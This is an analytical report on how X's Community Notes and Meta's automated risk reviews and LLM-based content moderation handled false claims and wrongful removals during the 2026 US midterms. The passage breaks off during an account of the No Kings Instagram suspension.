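A system can publish many notes and still miss the most important false claims, so researchers have to start with false posts and check how many carry a note. In October 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, did this for the midterms, but on X rather than Meta's platforms.

A study of X posts that spread false claims about the elections found that 93.1% had no note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Thirteen posts had one, which implies a sample of just under 190. One of the false posts claimed that New York and California had made it illegal for voters to show identification. Elon Musk, who owns X and has 241.5 million followers there, promoted at least four of the false claims in posts that had no note.

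The 93.1% figure refers to posts, although NewsGuard described it as a share of false "claims". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) reports that 23 of the 27 sampled claims spread without a note on any of the posts. That is 85%, which is still a poor result. Some posts may have gained notes after NewsGuard checked, but by then they had drawn millions of interactions.

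The study is good evidence about X but only indirect evidence about Meta. The two companies use the same basic algorithm, so a claim that splits raters by party should be hard to correct on either platform. But the platforms have different users, and posts spread differently on each. NewsGuard's tracker recorded 382 appearances of the 27 false claims across 12 platforms, 55% of them on X, according to EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026).

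X has no single failure rate that could be applied to Facebook, because the share of false posts that get a note depends heavily on which posts are counted. In September 2026 Indicator checked the posts that AFP's American bureau had debunked since April 2025 and found that 20.5% of those on X had a note, about three times the share NewsGuard found for election claims.

Indicator found notes on 3.0% of the Instagram posts that AFP had debunked. Posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. Meta replied that its programme is newer than X's and needs time to develop. That is reasonable, and the sample includes posts from the weeks when Meta had barely begun to publish notes. The sample also leaves out Facebook and Threads, where political notes are more common. Still, this is the most direct comparison of the two companies,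 and Meta did much worse. Nobody has published a study like NewsGuard's for Meta's platforms during the midterms, so there is no good reason yet to think that Meta added notes to a larger share of false election posts than X did.

X's earlier record suggests that the process can fail when contributors have to agree on a note. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024 election. Fortune (2024) reported that 209 of them, or 74%, did not display an accurate note. Contributors had proposed accurate notes for those posts, according to the Oversight Board's summary, but the notes did not win enough agreement.

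### Delay, trust and sharing

Agreement also takes time. The Oversight Board cited one analysis in which notes on X appeared an average of 65.7 hours after the original post. At that pace, a false post made on the Sunday afternoon before a Tuesday election would get its note on Wednesday morning. Another study put the average delay at 26 hours and found that only 8.3% of the notes proposed between January 2021 and January 2025 were ever published. During the riots that followed the 2024 killings in Southport, England, five prominent accounts that spread false information posted 1,060 times, and only one of those posts received a note.

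Fact-checkers were slow too, but Meta could down-rank a suspect post while waiting for them. Meta does not reduce a post's reach while a note is pending.

When a note appears in time, it works about as well as a fact-checker's label. In April 2022, Wojcik and colleagues surveyed Twitter users and showed some of them, chosen at random, misleading posts with notes that had scored well with the algorithm. Those users were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading post than users who saw the post without a note. That is close to the average effect of warning labels in Martel and Rand's pooled experiments, although the two projects used different questions and posts.

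Notes also reduced sharing without down-ranking. In a separate experiment on the live platform, Twitter randomly showed notes to some users and hid them from others. Those who saw the notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the post. Keith Coleman, who runs Community Notes at X, has pointed to later studies in which posts with notes were 60% less likely to be shared and 80% more likely to be deleted by their authors, as reported in Engadget's *X’s Community Notes feature has one job, and it’s failing*. Coleman has an interest in the programme's success, and Wojcik and colleagues worked for the company they were studying, but random assignment makes the experiment's result hard to dismiss. That result applies to people who see the note, and most of a post's audience may have seen the post before the note appeared.

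The strongest argument for notes is that they can persuade people who reject fact-checkers. In a survey that Wojcik and colleagues cited, about 70% of Republicans thought fact-checkers favoured one side. In their own survey, nearly 80% of Democrats and close to half of Republicans found the algorithm's chosen notes helpful. Despite this wide gap, the notes changed the beliefs of both parties' supporters by similar amounts. Bridging accounts for part of the notes' appeal. Republicans rated the algorithm's choices about ten percentage points more helpful than notes chosen in simpler ways, and Democrats rated them about three points more helpful.

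Community Notes also has 1.4 million contributors, and even a small fraction of them can look at more posts than Meta's ten American fact-checking partners could. The Board saw a further benefit for free expression, because a note responds to a post without suppressing it.

Meta also presents the system as independent of the company, since users decide what to annotate and which notes succeed. This is an advantage when the post comes from Zuckerberg or a politician Meta would rather not offend. But Meta still sets the threshold, admits the contributors and removes notes that break its rules. It also shows contributors fewer of the requested posts that its software rates as probable violations of its standards, and the Board worried that these may be the posts that most need a note. Outsiders can't check Meta's claims as fully as they can check X's, which they can test against public code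 and data.

Organised groups could also abuse the ratings. The Board cited research on X's system which found that if 5% to 20% of raters act in bad faith, they can keep chosen notes from appearing. Meta's two-week window also gives such a group time to get a published note removed. Meta told the Board that it monitors contributors' behaviour and had not detected any coordinated manipulation.

A wrong note can do damage even if it is never published. In October 2025 someone on X proposed a note claiming that an MSNBC clip of crowds at a protest in Boston dated from 2017. The clip was genuine and new, and the note was never published. But screenshots of the draft spread, and Senator Ted Cruz wrote a post based on it, which he later deleted, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

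### Notes written by AI

X has tried to increase the number of notes by letting outside developers connect AI writers to the system. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built one and ran it for three months from November 2025. It searched the web and X for evidence, assessed whether there was enough to justify a note, and if so submitted one labeled as AI-written. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written about the same posts.

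Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all found the AI notes helpful more often. The advantage was about ten percentage points among centrists and shrank towards both extremes, faster on the right. Raters were also more likely to say the AI notes used neutral language and good sources.

Yet X published only 13% of the AI notes, against 18% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attributed this mainly to timing. X let AI writers write notes on a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings, a median of 22 against 51. The algorithm's penalty on large intercepts holds down the score of any note with few ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored higher, at 0.21 against 0.18, but the difference in how many would have been published was not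 statistically significant.

These results measure what raters thought of the notes, and Li and Bakker did not have experts check the notes for accuracy. The AI writer did best on health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources exist. It had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, which is less encouraging for an election full of deepfakes.

Meta does not plan to let AI systems submit notes. Contributors may use AI to help them write, but a person must submit the note and counts as its author. The Board also saw risks in AI writers, because someone could tune them to favour a narrative while sounding neutral, and because many similar models might crowd out unusual viewpoints.

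Meta may lose some speed and coverage by keeping AI writers out, but more notes would not help with the claims that divide raters most. In the 2026 race for mayor of Los Angeles, a rumour spread on X that a count of 24,000 votes had included none for Spencer Pratt. County records contradicted it, the Associated Press explained how its results feed worked, and a federal prosecutor investigated and found nothing. DiResta reported in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that raters still could not agree on a note. AI could have summarised this clear evidence in seconds, but the algorithm required people on both sides to accept it.

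## The automation of reviews of new products and features

Risk review, which the lawmakers feared Meta was handing to AI, takes place before a product or change goes live, whereas fact-checks and Community Notes deal with posts already published. According to Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, the review covers privacy, safety, security and legal compliance (*How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, 2026).

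Suppose Meta's engineers wanted Facebook to recommend more political posts from accounts that users don't follow, and planned to launch the change a month before the midterms. A privacy reviewer would ask whether the software infers people's political views from what they read, and whether Meta has told them. A reviewer of "integrity" risks, Meta's term for problems such as violent content and falsehoods, would ask whether the change could spread a hoax about voting to people who don't follow its source. Fake accounts might also exploit the change. The review could end in rejection, approval, or approval with conditions, such as leaving new accounts out of the recommendations or waiting until after the vote.

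### Human reviewers and the privacy settlement

NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* reports that for years people carried out almost all of these reviews, and product teams could not release an update to billions of users until risk assessors approved it. In the example, the assessors could have kept the new recommendations out of the campaign altogether.

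Part of this process is legally required. In 2012 Facebook settled a case with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, and agreed to run a privacy programme covering current and future products (FTC, 2024). The FTC opened a new investigation after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data to profile voters. It accused Facebook of breaking the 2012 agreement by deceiving users about how much control they had over their information. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a new 20-year order (FTC, 2019).

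The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) requires Meta to conduct a privacy review before it introduces any new or modified product, service or practice, and to record the outcome. If a change poses a material risk to users' data, Meta must also write a report on the risks, the safeguards and any known alternatives it chose not to use. An outside assessor examines the whole programme every two years and may not rely mainly on what Meta's managers say.

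The order protects users' information and does not cover whether a feature spreads false claims about voting. In the order, "integrity" means protecting data from unauthorised destruction, corruption or falsification. Meta could therefore stop reviewing election risks entirely without breaching the order. Automating the review does not in itself breach the order either, because the order does not require a person to carry it out.

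### From the questionnaire to the "instant decision"

Meta had begun to weaken the reviewers' veto before NPR reported on the use of AI. In early 2025 Kalley Huang of The Information, a technology news site, reported in *Meta Curbs Privacy Teams' Sway Over Product Releases* that product teams would make the final decision on which privacy risks were acceptable and whether to launch. Executives said the reviews had slowed releases. In March Protti told staff in an internal post that Meta was "empowering product teams".

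The internal documents that NPR obtained that spring included a slide on the new process, which has three steps:

1. The product team fills in a questionnaire about its project.
2. In most cases the team receives an "instant decision" from an AI-driven system, which identifies areas of risk and sets requirements for dealing with them.
3. Before launch, the team confirms that it has met those requirements.

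People would still review some projects, including those that involved new risks or needed more feedback in the product team's view. But manual review would no longer be the default, and the product team would decide whether to ask for it. One Meta employee told NPR that the rollout had been speeding up through April and May.

Under this process, the review of the political recommendations would depend heavily on how the engineers filled in the form. The system might flag a risk that called for human review if they mentioned the election, but return a few standard data requirements if they described the change as a routine adjustment to ranking. NPR did not list the form's questions, so it is unclear whether any of them ask about elections.

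The "up to 90%" that the lawmakers cited is a share of assessments, not of reviewers or risk. Most changes to an app are small, so the remaining 10% could include nearly all the serious risks if Meta sorts its projects well. Meta reviews an average of 1,800 products, features and data practices a month, according to its *Privacy progress update*. If the system handled 90% of them, it would decide 1,620 and leave 180 to people.

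Meta said it was automating only "low-risk decisions", but the documents suggest a wider ambition. They show that Meta was considering automated reviews in sensitive areas such as AI safety, risks to young people and integrity, which would include the example's questions about hoaxes and fake accounts. They do not establish that Meta went ahead with automated integrity reviews.

Users in the European Union may have kept more protection than American voters, who had no comparable arrangement. Meta said in an internal announcement that decisions and oversight for products and user data in the EU would stay with its European headquarters in Ireland. NPR linked this to EU rules such as the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to police harmful content more strictly. Meta did not promise in the announcement that people would do every European review.

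### The objections and Meta's reply

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that Meta evaluates them on how quickly they launch products and not mainly on privacy. In his experience, some self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". His criticism would apply even to an excellent AI system, because a system that works from a questionnaire can assess only what the team included in its answers.

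Other insiders worried that new products would face less challenge before launch. A former executive said that releasing more products with "less rigorous scrutiny and opposition" creates higher risks because Meta becomes less likely to prevent harm before it starts. An employee close to the reviews called the change "fairly irresponsible" and said reviewers supplied "the human perspective of how things can go wrong". Another former employee doubted that the change would serve even Meta's own interests, because outside scrutiny of each new product regularly finds problems that Meta should have taken more seriously. Apart from Krieger, these critics spoke anonymously, and some may have been defending their own jobs or those of former colleagues, but they described the old process from first-hand experience.

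Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025), of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, argued in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* that AI reproduces patterns from its training, so it would copy Meta's past approvals and miss new kinds of risk. They also argued that a technical check is not enough, because the harm often comes from how people use a product. Their example was a Facebook tool that let advertisers choose the race of the people who would see housing ads. The tool worked as its designers intended, but it let advertisers discriminate.

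Their claim that AI cannot identify new risks is too strong. Current language models can reason about situations not in their training data, and they could easily suggest that fake accounts might exploit a new recommendation system. The point about past approvals is better. Meta says that when senior experts decide a difficult case, it turns their decision into a requirement for later projects. A mistake in the first decision could then spread to many products, whether or not a model trained on it.

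But even several layers of human approval can fail badly. According to the same article, Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff, along with its chief ethicist, had approved an internal policy that allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, though this was a policy document, not a product review.

Meta defended the change, telling Fortune (2025) that technology would add "consistency and predictability" to low-risk decisions while human experts handled "novel or complex issues". It told NPR that it was auditing the automated decisions on projects that no person had assessed. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade on public policy at Facebook and now runs a consultancy, said that AI could cut duplicated work and that a company wanting both speed and quality would need more AI, but that people had to check the systems.

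Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, described the tool more narrowly in June 2025. He said it flagged the legal and policy requirements that applied to a product and did not make decisions about risk, according to CPO Magazine's *Meta Announces New Layoff of Privacy Compliance Employees*. This is hard to reconcile with the phrase "instant decision" on a slide. The two descriptions could both be accurate if experts wrote the requirements in advance and the system only selected which ones applied, but that selection would still be a judgement about risk. If the system fails to connect a ranking change with elections, it will not apply any election requirement.

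Meta's reply therefore depends on how reliably it can tell low-risk changes from high-risk ones before anyone examines them closely. Privacy risks are easier to judge. Meta gives the example of a rule that it must delete a user's data within a set time after a request, and an engineer or a program can test whether a product does that. Nobody can write an equally simple test for whether a new recommendation system will help spread a false story about voting, because that depends on what people post, who tries to manipulate the system and how close the election is.

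Later audits also help less with elections than with privacy. Meta can delete data that a feature shouldn't have collected and fix the feature, but if an audit in December finds that a change in October sent voting hoaxes to millions of people, the election is over and Meta can only prevent a repeat.

### What changed after May 2025

In October 2025 Meta cut staff in its risk organisation. It did not say how many jobs would go, but insiders told the New York Times that more than 100 would go and that most of those affected reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). CPO Magazine's account of the same reporting instead says that at least 100 people were losing their jobs or moving to other ones. Meta also merged its Global Security and Privacy team with two other groups into a unit called Regulatory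 Compliance Programs.

In a memo to staff explaining the cuts, Protti wrote that moving from "bespoke, manual reviews" to a more automated process had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". By then the division of labour between AI and people was somewhat clearer than in NPR's documents. AI would review low-risk updates, which people would audit later, and people would still review products and updates with high or novel risks.

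Meta cut the jobs less than a year before the midterm campaign, including those of people who assessed integrity risks. The cuts do not prove that reviews got worse, because if AI had taken over the routine work, fewer people could have handled the difficult cases just as well. Meta describes its risk and compliance organisation as "dozens of teams" without giving a headcount, so the share of reviewers who left is unknown. The organisation may have shrunk again in the company-wide layoffs of May 2026.

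Protti gave a fuller public account in March 2026. He said Meta had turned its privacy review into a broader risk review "with AI at its core". The system fills in documents, finds the relevant requirements and scans proposals and code for problems while engineers are still working. Scanning the code partly addresses Krieger's objection, since it can reveal a use of data that the team forgot to mention. Scanning is less useful for the election questions, because code that recommends political posts may have no faults and still help a hoax spread.

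Protti also wrote that in most cases AI does "a first pass" and experts "are double checking for accuracy". This could mean that an expert checks each result before launch, which would give people a larger role than NPR's documents suggested, or that experts check samples afterwards, in which case little had changed. The second reading seems more likely, because he wrote that manual processes should be "the fallback — not the default" and that Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year.

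Protti said the results were "clear" and that reviews were now faster and more accurate, but he published no figures. To check his claim, readers would need to know how often human auditors disagreed with the system and how often they found a serious risk that it had missed. They would also need the same figures for the old human reviews, which certainly made mistakes. NPR's documents could not provide these figures because they described a process that Meta was still introducing.

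Nobody has publicly traced any harm in the midterms to an automated review. That is only weak evidence that the system worked, because outsiders rarely learn which changes Meta made to its feeds, let alone who or what approved them. The AI likeness tool that Meta withdrew in the summer of 2026 could become a test case if the public learns what kind of review it passed.

Under the FTC's order, Meta must give the outside assessor a list of all its privacy review decisions every quarter, and the FTC can ask for the same report. The assessor could use those records to test whether automated reviews miss risks to users' data. The order does not assign anyone to do the same for risks to elections.

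## The use of language models to moderate posts

AI has also taken over much of Meta's content enforcement. The company first reduced automation in January 2025, when it set its software to search for fewer kinds of violation. In March 2026 it began using LLMs to judge posts that human reviewers, many of them employed by contractors, used to handle. The lawmakers objected to the 2025 reduction but not to the use of LLMs.

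### From detection to appeal

Suppose a Facebook post tells voters in Georgia that they can skip the queue by texting their choice to a phone number. The post breaks Meta's ban on false claims about how to vote. Meta may find it through a user's report or through proactive detection, in which software scans posts that nobody has reported.

A classifier, a program that has learned from posts people have already judged, scores how likely a post is to break a rule. If the score is above a set threshold, the system removes the post without human review. Posts with middling scores go to a reviewer, and those with low scores stay up. The user can appeal a removal but may also get a strike, which can lead to account restrictions. Users can clear a first strike for a less serious violation by taking a short course. Nearly half of those who answered a question about it said they hadn't known the rule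 they broke, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

The threshold determines which mistakes the system makes. In this invented example, a classifier scores 100,000 posts about voting from 0 to 1, and 1,000 of the posts break a rule:

| Threshold for removal | Violations removed | Violations missed | False positives | Share of removals that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
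| 0.60 | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 47% |
| 0.80 | 750 | 250 | 200 | 79% |
| 0.95 | 500 | 500 | 25 | 95% |

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 keeps 175 harmless posts from being removed but leaves up 250 more that break the rules. No setting avoids both kinds of error, because some harmless posts closely resemble violations. For example, a local reporter who quotes the text-to-vote message to warn people about it uses the same words as the hoaxer.

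Human reviewers make the trade-off less severe. Meta could automatically remove every post that scores above 0.95 and have people check the 1,375 posts between 0.60 and 0.95, 400 of which are violations. A better model would also help if it scored the reporter's warning much lower than the hoax.

### The cutback of January 2025

Zuckerberg announced the cutback and the end of fact-checking in the same video, which Hendrix (2025) transcribed in *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations*. Meta's filters had scanned for every type of violation, but would now focus on illegal and "high-severity" ones. Meta would act on lesser violations only after someone reported them. It would also require "much higher confidence" before the filters took anything down. Zuckerberg called the change "a trade-off" in which Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but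 also remove fewer innocent people's posts and accounts.

In the example, Meta raised the threshold and, for lesser violations, stopped checking posts that nobody had reported. Relying on reports works worst when a false post circulates among people who agree with it, because few of them will want to report it. Meta also began recommending political posts again, so it was spreading more political content while checking less of it.

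In December 2024 Meta was removing millions of items a day, and it estimated that one or two in every ten removals may have been wrong. It audited its automated systems and switched off those that made too many mistakes so that it could work on them. In some cases it also required several layers of review before a removal, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). By the end of March 2025 it had halved the number of mistakes in the United States, and by the summer it had cut them by more than 75%.

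SMEX, a digital rights group based in Beirut, objected that mistakes had fallen partly because Meta was looking for fewer violations. The arithmetic supports this. In the third quarter of 2025, about one in ten removals worldwide was still wrong. If the American error rate was similar, it had at most halved since December 2024, from two in ten. For the number of mistakes to fall by 75%, the number of removals would also have had to fall by at least half.

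Removals fell sharply in some categories. Facebook acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, its lowest figure since 2018, and its spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million in one quarter, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Meta had also dropped restrictions on what people could say about immigration and gender, which explains some of the fall in action on hateful content.

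The improvement is real despite SMEX's point, because someone whose lawful post stays up is better off whether Meta's software became more accurate or just less active. But a less active system also leaves more violations in place, and a count of mistakes alone does not show how many.

### Language models in place of reviewers

Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* pointed out that Meta expanded one kind of automation while it cut another. Kaplan said in January 2025 that LLMs were already giving a "second opinion" on some content before Meta acted. By May, Meta was also using them to remove posts from reviewers' queues when it was highly confident they broke no rule.

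Unlike an older classifier, an LLM can read the rule alongside the post and consider the context, including whether the writer is joking or quoting someone else. Older tools often struggled with satire and with changes in everyday language. Meta (2026) said in March that its new systems worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with its earlier coverage of about 80 languages, and could quickly learn regional code words, slang and the meanings of emoji.

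In the same announcement, Meta said it would deploy these systems over "the next few years" and rely less on outside vendors. Those vendors include Accenture, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta promised to introduce each system only after it had consistently performed better than existing methods. It also said people would keep making the most serious decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

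In early tests, the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They found 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no team had caught before. They also helped to cut user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by more than 80%. This last result is the most relevant to elections, because impersonating a senator is much like impersonating a celebrity. Meta did not report a test on false information about voting.

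The rollout then moved faster than "the next few years" suggests. By June, LLMs had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests, and Meta aimed to automate 90% or more in some categories of violation by the end of 2026. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) takes these figures from a Financial Times report. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the 50% figure to 2025, but June 2026 fits better with a deployment that Meta announced in March. Meta has not said whether false voting information is one of the categories with the 90% target.

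Meta told the Financial Times that its models made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. A lower threshold for flagging posts would normally find more violations but also produce more false positives, so the two figures together suggest that the models are better than the reviewers at telling violations from harmless posts.

The gains are modest, though, and Meta did not give the rates behind them. If reviewers got 100 of every 1,000 decisions wrong, the models would get 87 wrong. If reviewers found 500 of every 1,000 violations, the models would find 550 and miss 450. The figures are averages, so the models could do worse than people on a rare type of violation and still do better overall.

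During the rollout, Meta also told staff to switch moderation from Google's Gemini to Muse Spark, the first in a new series of models from its own Superintelligence Labs. It is unclear which model produced the 13% and 10% figures. A switch like this requires new tests even if the new model is better, because two models can give the same post different scores, so a threshold that suits one may be too strict or too lax for the other.

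Some employees thought Meta was moving too fast. They complained that the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that Meta lacked good enough metrics to judge the models' performance, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta rejected the criticism. The first complaint proves little, since human reviewers also remove harmless posts. The lack of good metrics is more serious because Meta had promised to deploy only systems that beat its existing methods, and it can't keep that promise without measuring the systems' performance well.

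Sources also told the Financial Times that Meta was automating mainly to help pay for its huge investments in AI, and that it stood to save billions of dollars. Meta denied that cost was the reason. The models could both save money and be more accurate, but a company counting on the savings has an incentive to be lenient in deciding whether a model is ready.

Meta trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. These are better examples than first decisions because a reviewer has looked again at a disputed case. But the models may still copy reviewers' mistakes. As people decide fewer cases, Meta will also have fewer new human decisions to train the models on when hoaxers change tactics.

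*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Meta's AI was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake and that users could often appeal only to more AI. This seems to conflict with Meta's promise in March about appeals, unless people were handling only some of them. In the autumn, Meta wrongly restricted several political accounts.

### What Meta's error rates measure

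Meta's best-known figure on mistakes comes from its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), which says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted on Facebook and Instagram worldwide in three months. Meta put that total at "hundreds of billions" of items. Even 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million, so the number of wrongful removals could still be very large.

The actual number was lower than that ceiling. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reported more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the quarter, a total of about 52.7 million, or roughly 570,000 a day. If people posted at least 200 billion items, Meta wrongly removed less than 0.03% of them, so its claim was true by a wide margin.

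But most of those items were holiday photos, birthday greetings and other posts that any moderation system would be unlikely to remove, and including them makes almost any system look accurate. The share of removals that were correct, which Meta publishes as "enforcement precision", is more informative for a user whose post has disappeared. In the third quarter of 2025, precision was over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram. By the end of June 2026, it averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). This means that about one removal in eleven on Facebook and one in twelve or thirteen on Instagram was still a mistake.

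Instagram's improvement coincided with the spread of LLMs, but other changes may have contributed, and Facebook barely improved over the same period. Precision covers only removals, so it doesn't count harmless posts that Meta hid or showed to fewer people, which was one of the employees' complaints.

Three-month averages can also hide a one-day spike in false positives. In late 2025 a bug more than doubled false positives for what Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) called "a very brief period". At the rate of the previous quarter, a day with twice the usual number of false positives would add only about 1% to the quarter's total. If that day were 3 November 2026, people could lose hundreds of thousands of extra posts while voting was under way.

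Missed violations affect prevalence, the estimated share of content views that go to rule-breaking content. Meta has repeatedly reported that prevalence stayed about the same in most areas. That was generally true from one report to the next, but the changes added up in at least one area, violent and graphic content on Facebook:

| Period | Prevalence | Meta's main explanation for the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
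| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | New training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to proactive detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | "Real world events" |

Prevalence roughly tripled in a year and a half. Changes in measurement accounted for some of the rise, and wars or attacks can lead people to share more violent footage. But Meta attributed part of the rise in early 2025, and another rise that spring, to its effort to reduce mistakes, an effect Zuckerberg had predicted.

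LLMs have since helped to reverse a smaller increase in nudity and sexual activity on Facebook. Its prevalence fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta credited LLMs with closing gaps in enforcement. In 2026, Meta also began using AI to help measure prevalence. If the models that measure violations miss the same kinds of posts as the models that look for them, the estimate will also leave out some of those posts.

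In their ninth question, the lawmakers asked how much content Meta had taken down since January 2025. Meta's figures on removals already provide part of the answer, but the latest data stop at the end of June 2026 and do not cover the campaign. Meta moved from quarterly to half-yearly reports in 2026, and if it keeps to that timetable, figures for the autumn will come out in 2027.

### Holocaust denial on Instagram

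The Holocaust-denial clips that the lawmakers cited, from *Fortune*'s report of November 2025, complicate Meta's case for fewer mistakes. Meta's rules still ban Holocaust denial, but even a clip with millions of views barely affects the company's statistics, since five million views would be 0.005% of 100 billion.

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US group that fights antisemitism, provided some of the evidence about timing that the lawmakers lacked. Nick Fuentes, a white supremacist banned from Instagram since 2021, wrote in May 2025 that Instagram had "relaxed its content moderation" and "stopped taking my clips down". Fuentes has an interest in seeming popular, and the ADL warned against taking white supremacists at their word, but it found evidence that supported his claim that his clips were spreading on the platform despite the ban.

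In April 2026 the ADL published a test of how Instagram responded to reports of extremist and hateful content. Jewish Insider (2026) reported that the group had identified 105 accounts linked to Fuentes's followers, which together had more than 1.4 million followers. The accounts often posted Holocaust denial and praise of Hitler. Instagram failed to remove 93% of the content that the ADL reported.

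Meta replied that it had removed over two-thirds of the flagged accounts and posts before the ADL published its findings, and that some of the others broke no rule. Both sides' figures can be right, because the ADL had allowed two weeks for a response, according to Jewish Insider, and Meta may have removed most of the material after that deadline. If so, Meta agreed that most of it broke the rules but acted late.

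The delay is a particular problem for the January 2025 policy. Meta had said it would rely on users' reports for lesser violations, and Zuckerberg's examples of serious violations did not include hateful posts. If Instagram leaves most reported posts up for two weeks, neither its filters nor its users' reports provide much protection in the meantime. A voting hoax reported two weeks before election day could do all its damage in that time.

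*Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. This suggests that the problem goes beyond one network of accounts. The finding is compatible with Meta's figures on mistakes, because Meta could be removing fewer innocent posts while leaving up more hateful ones, as one would expect after it raised the threshold. The Center may also be counting some comments that Meta now allows.

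Meta's best response to this evidence is a more accurate model, because returning to the old threshold would bring back the old false positives. Holocaust deniers often use code words and symbols to avoid filters, and an LLM should recognise these more easily than an older classifier. *Fortune*'s report came out before the March deployment, and the ADL's test appeared only weeks after it, so neither shows how well LLMs handle such material when Meta uses them widely.

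### The rules on voting

Meta kept its ban on false statements about when, where and how to vote for the midterms, along with its broader ban on misinformation likely to interfere directly with an election. The text-to-vote hoax breaks both rules, as would an American version of the fake Irish news bulletin. Meta said in March that the move to more advanced AI would not change its Community Standards.

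Meta can do less to find posts that break a rule without changing the rule itself. It says its filters now focus on severe violations, and it lists terrorism, child exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams, but not false voting information. Meta may still scan for false voting information, but it has not said whether it does or waits for a report. If it waits, a hoax in the last days of a campaign could stay up for days instead of minutes.

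Meta also has not published how accurate its LLMs are on these rules. Their good results on scams and sexual solicitation may not carry over, because the evidence in those cases is often in the post or the account itself, while the truth of a claim about voting can depend on facts that are in neither. For example, a judge might order one county to keep its polling stations open until nine because the machines failed that morning. A model that relied on the previous week's official hours would then remove posts with the correct closing time just when voters needed them.

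A current language model could accurately check posts about voting if Meta connected it to up-to-date information from election officials, and it could check far more posts than a team of reviewers could. Meta has not said whether it uses a model this way.

It is also unclear how well the systems moderate posts in languages other than English, and many Americans discuss elections in Spanish, Chinese or Vietnamese. The Oversight Board warned in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* that systems that handle language and context poorly both miss violations and remove harmless posts. Meta's figure of 98% is the share of people whose languages the new systems cover, and does not measure how well the systems work in each language.

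The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, reached a similar view in October. It found that platforms had disclosed little about how they tested their automated and crowdsourced systems, and called relying mainly on them during a fast-moving election "an untested proposition", as Wallace reported. Meta may have run such tests privately. To show that its models were ready for the midterms, Meta would need to publish, for each language, how many false voting claims they missed, how many true ones they removed, and how long each decision took.

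## Political accounts wrongly restricted in autumn 2026

In the last weeks of the campaign, Meta's most public failures were wrongful restrictions of political accounts. The lawmakers who wrote to Zuckerberg in August had feared the opposite, that Meta would leave too much content up. Its systems restricted accounts belonging to a protest movement, a Senate candidate and, in Brazil, the campaign of a president seeking re-election. In each case Meta blamed errors in its systems, as Wallace reported, and some of the people affected suspected political motives.

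### The No Kings suspension

No Kings is a coalition that has organised mass protests against President Trump since 2025. Its fourth national day of action, on Saturday 17 October 2026, was meant to get people to vote early. Two days later the No Kings Coalition (2026) wrote to Zuckerberg with a timeline of what had happened to its Instagram account, in US Eastern Time:

- **About 1:30 p.m.** Meta suspended the account. The page vanished and its administrators could not get in.
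- **3:03 p.m.** The page became visible again. Meta admitted by email that it had been wrong to take the account offline.
- **5:41 p.m.** Administrators regained access.

Followers therefore could not see the page for about an hour and a half, but the coalition was unable to post for more than four hours, at the height of its events. The coalition said Meta took about 90 minutes to respond and restored the page only after a public backlash.

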